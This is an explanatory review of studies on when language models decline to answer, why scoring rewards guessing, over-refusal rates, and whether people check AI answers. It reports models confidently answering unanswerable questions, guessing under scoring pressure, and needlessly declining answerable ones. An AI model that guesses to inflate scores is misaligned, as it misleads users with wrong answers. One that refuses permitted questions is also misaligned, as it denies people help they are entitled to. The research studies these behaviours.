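Out of 100 questions, Claude Sonnet 4 got 9 right and 6 wrong and declined 85. If it had to answer them all, it would get about 25 right and 75 wrong, or roughly four new errors for each new right answer. Forcing it to answer is worthwhile only if an error does less than a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good. DeepSeek-V3 would make about eight new errors for each new right answer.

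Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was almost as likely to be right on the questions it declined as on those it answered, so users could learn very little from its refusals about which questions it could not answer correctly.

Pan and colleagues used four first-pass prompts with different degrees of caution. With the more cautious prompts, models declined more often and a larger share of their remaining answers were right, but the Refusal Index changed little. Caution mainly affected how many questions the models declined, and hardly improved their choice of which to decline. Like these prompts, a Refusal Breaker prompt gives the model no new knowledge, so it probably wouldn't improve that choice either.

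More accurate models were only slightly better at choosing when to decline, and Qwen3-32B had the same index, 0.34, with reasoning on or off. A model's family predicted the index better than its size did, and the two Claude models scored highest.

Incomplete or contradictory documents made refusals less dependable. Five models averaged 0.48 on questions that required them to recall facts from Wikipedia, and 0.56 when given documents that supported a false statement. The average fell to 0.32 when the documents lacked the answer, and to 0.24 when they contradicted one another. A developer who pastes in the wrong page of a library's documentation therefore can't rely on the model to detect the mistake.

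Small differences in the index may not mean much. For Gemma-3-12B, the published value of 0.25 lies outside its own 95% confidence interval of −0.07 to 0.19. The experiment covered only short factual questions, not code, and Pan and colleagues say the index may not apply to refusals made for safety.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues give a two-part explanation for why models guess when they could decline. The first part concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, their analysis predicts that a model with only its initial training will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

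Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know". But developers compare models and training methods on tests that usually give no credit for that answer, so methods that produce more guesses tend to score higher.

Allowing a model to decline may not be enough to stop it from guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three tries, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

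A follow-up in *Nature* shows how scoring can change which model looks better. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, first with the plain question and then with an instruction to make a best guess:

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
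| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini gave more right answers than GPT-5-mini but made almost four times as many errors. When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini gave more right answers. Guessing raised its share of right answers by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9, or almost ten new errors for each new right answer. That ratio is a little worse than the estimate for DeepSeek-V3, but both GPT-5-mini figures were measured.

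In February 2026, the researchers tested a way to reduce errors on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, compared its two answers, and declined to answer if they disagreed. This lowered GPT-5's share of right answers from 49% to 42%, but raised its average score from 0.05 to 0.28 under scoring that subtracted a point for each wrong answer.

Telling the model how it would be scored also helped. When the prompt explained a scoring rule equivalent to losing one point per error, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 without the second answer, and the other three models improved too. A user could add a similar statement to an ordinary prompt. But when the penalty was three or nine points per error, all four models scored below zero, worse than if they had declined every question.

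These results show that common tests reward guessing, but they don't prove that the tests caused the models to guess. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, provide more direct evidence by changing what they rewarded in training. Their small, three-billion-parameter model learned to decline 68% of unanswerable questions, but it also declined 20% of answerable ones. When they left unanswerable questions out of the training, those figures were 4% and 0.5%. When they kept the unanswerable questions but removed the penalty for declining answerable ones, the figures were 82% and 36%.

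*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" could reduce wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. This supports the view that how readily a model declines to answer depends heavily on what its training rewards.

### Questions that have no answer

Liang and colleagues also measured how often existing models decline questions that are clearly worded but can't be answered from the information given. Their test, Abstain-Test, has about 2,900 questions, some answerable and some not. The third column below shows how often models that declined an unanswerable question correctly explained why it couldn't be answered.

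| Model | Unanswerable questions declined | Correct reason, of those declined | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58% | 86% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52% | 89% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 57% | 54% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% | 5% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 0% | 9% |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 68% | 81% | 20% |

Each of the five existing models declined fewer than 60% of the unanswerable questions. Refusal Breaker can't help when a model answers such a question, because the pattern applies only after a model has declined. A developer who asks about a FastAPI setting that doesn't exist may therefore get a confident answer that doesn't trigger the pattern.

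The rates also depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 declined 64% of the unanswerable questions in another set, SelfAware, but only 9% in Abstain-QA. Abstain-QA is multiple-choice, and Liang and colleagues had removed "I don't know" from its options, so a model could decline only by rejecting every option.

Reasoning training may make models worse at declining unanswerable questions. DeepSeek-R1 declined fewer of them than DeepSeek-V3 on all three tests. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites AbstentionBench, where models also became worse at declining after reasoning training. The DeepSeek models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

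*PhantomBench* asks models about things that don't exist, and finds that their behaviour is a good guide to how they handle real but rare things. A developer who plans to ask about an obscure library could first ask about an invented one. If the model describes the invented library in detail, its answers about the real one need checking.

### Whether the stated reason is correct

Refusal Breaker first asks the model to explain why it can't answer, which is useful only if the explanation is right. Liang and colleagues give the example of a problem that defines a positive number x by cos(arctan(x)) = x and asks for x² + y without defining y. A model could invent a value for y, or decline and give an irrelevant reason, but the user learns what to add only if the model declines and points out that y is missing.

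The two DeepSeek models gave the correct reason in nearly nine out of ten of their refusals, while Qwen2.5 7B did so in about one in twenty. The DeepSeek scores may be too high, because OpenAI's o4-mini judged each explanation by comparing it with a reference, and the references came from a process that used DeepSeek-V3.

The smaller models may have been able to find the problem despite their low scores. Liang and colleagues added five worked examples to the prompt, one of them an unanswerable question with a suitable reply. Qwen2.5 7B then declined about as many unanswerable questions as before, but gave the correct reason in about 80% of those refusals. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 62% to 59%.

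This is encouraging for Refusal Breaker because it suggests that a prompt can get the model to include a useful explanation it would otherwise omit. But the pattern contains only a request, which may work less well than an example. Someone who uses the pattern often could add an example to it.

A correct explanation also doesn't guarantee a useful rewording. In the maths problem, the model could offer to find x² instead, which is about 0.618, but the user still wouldn't have x² + y. Liang and colleagues tested the explanations but no reworded questions, so their results support only the half of the pattern that asks for an explanation.

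Their test also checks whether an explanation fits the question, not whether it describes what led the model to decline. An explanation could fit the question and still misstate the cause, particularly if a safety rule caused the refusal, and the experiment did not cover such refusals.

### Declining too much

Pushing a model to answer makes more sense if it often declines questions it could have answered correctly (over-refusal). In Abstain-Test, the existing models in the table declined between 9% and 13% of the answerable questions. These figures somewhat overstate over-refusal, because the models would have got some of those questions wrong.

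Altinisik and colleagues use a stricter measure when they compare versions of the same model. They count a refusal as needless only if the original model had answered that question correctly. By this measure, methods that reduce errors can be costly:

| Qwen2.5 3B on trivia questions | Right | Wrong | Needlessly declined | Rightly declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to decline what it used to get wrong | 33.5% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 38.5% |
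| Declines when its repeated answers disagree | 14.8% | 1.7% | 40.6% | 42.8% |
| Trained to check itself first | 50.0% | 13.7% | 8.3% | 28.0% |

The original model got 55.5% right and 40.5% wrong. In the second row, almost half of the refusals were needless, so making that version answer would restore about one right answer for each new error. That ratio is far better than GPT-5-mini's when told to guess, which was ten errors per right answer. Whether pressing a model for an answer is worthwhile therefore depends on how cautious the model already is, which a user usually can't tell from a single refusal.

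Over-refusal for safety reasons needs a different test, since the model may know the answer and decline only because the question sounds dangerous. Researchers write harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as "How do I kill a Python process?", and count how many the model declines. They also include dangerous requests, since a model that answered everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The over-refusal rate alone can mislead, because it can fall when the model gets better at telling the two kinds of question apart or when it becomes more willing to answer anything.

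A model can also give a partial answer instead of answering in full or refusing. With GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI introduced a training method called safe completions, which judges whether the reply is safe instead of only whether the request looks dangerous. The model can then answer the harmless part of a question, or give general information without details that could cause harm. If it has to refuse, the training encourages it to say why and suggest a safe alternative.

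This is close to what users request with Refusal Breaker, but they don't have to type anything. Liang and colleagues trained a model to do something similar with unanswerable questions, giving it 0.3 points for declining and another 0.7 for a correct explanation. The pattern is therefore likely to help most with models that still give bare refusals.

Partial answers can mislead users who aren't told what was left out. A developer who asks how attackers get past a login system might receive a sound but general list of defences and mistake it for a complete account of the risks. Asking the model whether it has left anything out would help here, even though it never refused.

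## Studies of whether people check what they are given

A fact list at the end of an answer prevents a mistake only if the reader looks something up and recognises the error. Researchers have studied how readers respond to similar aids, such as claims matched to sources, citations, explanations and warnings.

### A fact-checker that works from saved articles

In *Generative AI Steering and Human Authoring*, 36 computer science students researched security problems in Internet routing, a topic they had not studied, in two sessions a week apart. Half wrote their own notes. The other half got bullet-point summaries, with citations, that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the articles they had saved. These students could edit any bullet point and could also turn on a fact-checker, which compared each one with the cited articles and labelled it supported, partial, contradicted or missing evidence. They could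 accept, revise or dismiss any correction it suggested.

In the first session, students activated the fact-checker 4.2 times on average and accepted 1.2 corrections. In the second, they activated it 7.8 times and accepted 2.8. Accepted corrections equaled 29% of activations in the first session and 36% in the second. The share of suggested corrections that students accepted is unknown, because one activation could cover several bullet points and might produce no suggestions, so they may have ignored most of the corrections or accepted nearly all of them.

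Accepting every correction would have been a mistake. Two networking experts reviewed 60 of the fact-checker's verdicts, 15 of each kind. They agreed with 91% of the "supported" verdicts but only 68% of the "contradicted" and 63% of the "missing evidence" ones, because GPT-4o-mini sometimes failed to recognise evidence that used different words. (These percentages may be approximate, because any share of 15 verdicts should be a multiple of about 6.7%, and none of them is.) The fact-checker also failed to flag 22% of unsupported claims. The study doesn't report how many of the accepted corrections were right.

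Students also edited the bullet points directly, 2.9 times on average in the first session and 5.4 times in the second. About four in ten of these edits corrected a claim that had no basis in the cited article. So people do correct AI text, at least in a study where the source is one click away. The fact-checker may have helped them find some of these errors, but its effect is unknown because no group had the summaries without it.

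### What a list written from memory lacks

The fact-checker could contradict a summary because it had the articles to compare it with. A model that writes its fact list from memory has no such evidence, so the list will probably repeat any mistake in the answer.

A fact list written from memory also takes more work to use, because the reader has to find a source for each item, whereas the students could open the cited article. The list doesn't show which items are doubtful either, so a reader with time to look up only two has to guess which two matter most.

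"Supported" means that a saved article agrees with the claim, but the article may be out of date. "Missing evidence" may only mean that the student never saved the right page. Still, a developer using a chatbot with a search tool could ask it to add a link and the relevant passage to each item on the list, which would make the list much easier to check, provided the developer opens the links.

### Whether a tidy list raises trust

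In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people answers from a commercial chatbot with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some random. People reported significantly more trust in answers with citations, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations reported less trust, perhaps because they found bad ones, or because people who already had doubts were more likely to check.

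This study comes closest to measuring how a fact list affects trust, but it looked at citations and self-reported trust. It didn't measure how often people accepted a wrong answer.

A more detailed list of claims had the opposite effect on trust. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) had 26 researchers and engineers at NASA edit two AI-written drafts of about 300 words, based on four papers about Mars missions. They had about 20 minutes for each draft and could ask a chatbot about the papers. For one draft, they could click on a sentence in the chatbot's answer to see the passage it came from. For the other, they used PaperTrail, which splits the answer into claims, matches them to claims and evidence in the papers, and shows relevant claims that the answer left out.

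| Average result | Source passages | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of the edited text to the draft (1 = unchanged) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Ease of use | 5.05 | 4.48 |

The drop in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.015), but the participants did not edit the draft any more than before. More than half of them mentioned a lack of time, and many found the system slow. One wrote that the time limit made them depend on the AI more and check less.

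However, the similarity score is a rough measure of checking. Someone who verified a dozen claims and found them all correct would get the same score as someone who verified none, and correcting one wrong number would barely change it. Martin-Boyle and colleagues also excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, some for rushing through the tasks without using the system's features, so the results partly leave out the least careful readers.

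The two experiments' results may differ because PaperTrail showed readers what was wrong with an answer, while a random citation only made the answer look well supported. An ordinary fact list doesn't mark any faults, so it probably affects trust more as citations do. If so, the list may lead people to read the answer less carefully.

### Explanations of right and wrong answers

An explanation is useful if it helps readers accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Over-reliance means accepting wrong ones. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) measured how often people accepted right and wrong answers to difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high-school graduates who knew the basics but would struggle to solve most of the problems. Each judged eight answers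 from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. Each of the five groups of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation or none.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 points |
| An argument that it was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 points |
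| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 points |
| The full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 points |

When people saw arguments for and against an answer, they accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Seeing the full reasoning also made them accept more right answers, but it didn't change how often they accepted wrong ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided arguments genuinely helped people tell right from wrong, although the full reasoning widened the gap between the two acceptance rates by just as much. The two-sided arguments are better for a developer who mainly wants to avoid a security hole, because they reduced acceptance of wrong answers.

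It could also be due to chance. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgments, so the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 7 points. The fall in wrong answers accepted, from 54.2% to 46.9%, is about the same size. The paper gives no significance tests for its main results.

People were also poor judges of which explanations helped them. They rated the one-sided argument as helpful in 83% of cases, more than any other explanation, although the people who saw it accepted the most wrong answers. When people called the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and only 56% of their judgments were correct. The programmers described earlier likewise gave Cognitive Verifier the highest rating for accuracy when their code passed the fewest tests.

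Half of the answers in this experiment were wrong, far more than a good model would get wrong on routine questions. If a model is right 90% of the time, someone who accepts every answer will judge 90% of them correctly. Someone who accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as the full-reasoning group would judge only 72% correctly (0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 46%). An overall score can therefore make blind trust look sensible, even if one of the accepted errors lets an attacker log in. To measure over-reliance, researchers have to report results for wrong answers separately.

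A convincing but wrong explanation can make people less accurate than no explanation. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether factual claims were true. They were most accurate when they had a correct explanation from ChatGPT, but did worse than guessing when the explanation was wrong. On the claims that ChatGPT explained wrongly, people who saw only retrieved passages were right 54% of the time, compared with 49% for people with no help. That small difference may be chance, but the passages did not mislead people the way the explanations did. Participants often wrote that an explanation looked convincing, especially if it quoted a passage, even when the quotation or the reasoning was wrong.

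This is a reason to be careful with Reflection, the pattern in which the user asks a model to explain its answer. A fact list contains less argument and may be less persuasive, but a wrong item can still seem to confirm a wrong answer. Asking the model for the strongest reasons its answer might be wrong is a promising alternative, though there is little evidence for it.

Giving people sources seems safer than giving them explanations. Martin-Boyle and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Kim and others in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. But *Show me the evidence* (2026) notes that few people in such experiments open the sources. This and the finding on random citations suggest that a link helps only if it leads to good evidence and someone reads it.

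### Warnings and marked uncertainty

A fact list also serves as a warning that the answer may contain errors. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested a plain reminder beginning "Remember to verify this information". It also tested highlighting based on the probability the model gave to its words, and leaving out the final value so that people had to work it out from the intermediate steps.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues describe the reminder as potentially effective. They report that highlighting or leaving out the answer reduced over-reliance, but often took people longer and didn't reliably help them decide which answers to accept. Palod and colleagues are more negative. They write that the methods reduced over-reliance but did not improve appropriate reliance. This is probably because people rejected more right answers along with the wrong ones.

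Other evidence suggests that general warnings do little. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) had 52 people, mostly young, well educated and familiar with technology, rate AI answers with disclaimers, and concluded that the disclaimers were ineffective even for them. However, it relied on people's own ratings and did not measure whether they had read the disclaimers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a randomized trial whose title states that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail.

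A warning about a specific claim may work better than a general disclaimer, and *The Transparency Trap* recommends testing such warnings. This would favour a fact list, since an item like "check that bcrypt uses only the first 72 bytes" tells readers what to look up. But *To Rely or Not to Rely?* points out that people learn to ignore a warning that appears every time. The sample wording of Fact Check List asks for a list after every answer, so readers could learn to ignore the list too. Requesting it only for important answers or limiting it to two or three items would reduce this problem.

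### Prompts that make people stop and think

Reminders can also prompt people to think while they search, without giving them any new information about the answer. Singh, Guan and Rieh (2025), in *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Generative AI Search with Metacognitive Prompts*, asked 40 university students to use the AI search tool Perplexity for up to 25 minutes to research how AI affects education. Half of the students also received questions such as "What perspectives might you be missing from your current understanding?" The questions appeared to come from the software, but a researcher watched each student's screen and chose when to send them.

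| | With questions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of topics searched | 4.90 | 2.60 |
| Students who pursued an idea with follow-up searches | 80% | 50% |
| Students who used sources to check or add to an answer | 75% | 60% |
| Average number of sources opened | 3.75 | 2.75 |

The difference in topics was clear (p = 0.006). The difference in follow-up searches was borderline. Singh and colleagues report p = 0.047, but the usual correction for small samples raises it to about 0.10. The differences in the use of sources were not significant. The questions therefore led students to explore more widely, but the experiment gives only weak evidence that they checked more. Singh and colleagues did not measure whether students caught wrong answers, and the topic has few simple facts to get wrong.

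Timing seemed to matter. Some students ignored a question because it appeared while they were writing. The researcher could choose a question to suit what a student was doing, such as one about other perspectives when the student had looked only at the benefits of AI. A fact list comes after the answer, when the reader has finished reading it, but it can't be adapted to what the reader is doing.

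A reminder to think can also waste time. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) had 98 people judge 40 factual claims. Participants gave a first answer, could then ask for advice, and could change their answer afterwards. The researchers wrote the advice by hand in eight styles, using each style for five claims. Participants asked for advice 77% of the time, and average accuracy rose from 56% to 72%.

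Advice in the form of questions took people 18.3 seconds longer per claim than direct advice, and their accuracy did not improve. For the claim that Phil Knight created the shoe company ASICS, for example, the question was "How are Nike and ASICS connected?", while direct advice would have said that Knight co-founded Nike. Step-by-step explanations took 11.7 seconds longer than direct advice, but accuracy rose by about 22 percentage points. Direct advice also improved accuracy significantly and was the quickest and easiest to use. Advice that raised several competing interpretations was the hardest to use.

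Confidence rose with every style, including the questions that didn't improve accuracy. The style people liked most surrounded the key fact with extra context, but its effect on accuracy was not significant. Similarly, a developer who thinks about a fact list without looking anything up may feel more certain.

The ranking of the styles is not very reliable, because each claim appeared with only one style and some styles may have had easier claims. About 65% of the claims were false, so any advice that made people more suspicious could raise their scores. This may explain why deliberately absurd advice improved accuracy by 18 points. Sabouri and colleagues call the study exploratory.

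The result for questions makes sense, though, because a person who doesn't know how Nike and ASICS are connected learns nothing from being asked. For a fact list, this favours plain statements with sources over questions for the reader to think about. Open questions are still better when the reader passes them to a search engine or a separate conversation, as in the earlier experiments on self-checks, because the aim there is an independent answer.

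### Whether users know enough to judge the list

Palod and colleagues' findings cast doubt on the catalogue's assumption that the non-experts who use Fact Check List often know enough to judge the result. Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem.

| Correct judgments | Knew it | Might solve it | Could not solve it |
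|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80% | 47% | 47% |
| With an argument that it was right | 77% | 61% | 51% |
| With arguments for and against | 62% | 64% | 57% |
| With the full reasoning | 64% | 62% | 59% |

Without an explanation, people who didn't already know the solution did no better than chance. Explanations helped, but this group still fell well short of the 80% achieved by people who knew the solution and saw only the answer. The figures in the first column are uncertain because few participants knew the solutions. Two of those figures match 8 and 10 correct judgments out of 13.

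The assumption is more reasonable for accuracy, because someone with a fact list can look things up and the participants couldn't. A developer who has never heard of bcrypt can find its documentation and check the number of bytes. Completeness is harder to check, because a missing fact gives the reader nothing to search for. If the list doesn't mention that a signed token stays valid after logout, a newcomer is unlikely to think of it.

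Knowing something about a subject can discourage people from checking answers. One student in Singh and colleagues' study didn't question Perplexity's answers because they matched what the student already believed. Six of the 20 students who received no reminders stopped within ten minutes, and four of them had made only one search. They thought the first answer had told them enough.

Research experience did not solve the problem either. The NASA participants were mostly experienced and nearly all had advanced degrees, but Martin-Boyle and colleagues had chosen people who didn't know the four papers well. Some of them wanted to read the papers before editing the drafts. PaperTrail had already extracted claims from the papers, so it could show participants what an answer had left out. A model working from memory has no extracted claims to compare its list with.

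Writing their own notes may prepare people better for spotting omissions than having AI summaries. In the academic-search study, students who wrote notes made an average of 4.5 connections between concepts in a final written task, compared with 2.7 for students who had AI summaries, although the summary group covered more concepts. Someone who understands how tokens, logout and expiry times are related has a better chance of noticing that one of them is missing. The study did not test whether students noticed omissions, and both groups could consult their saved material while they wrote.
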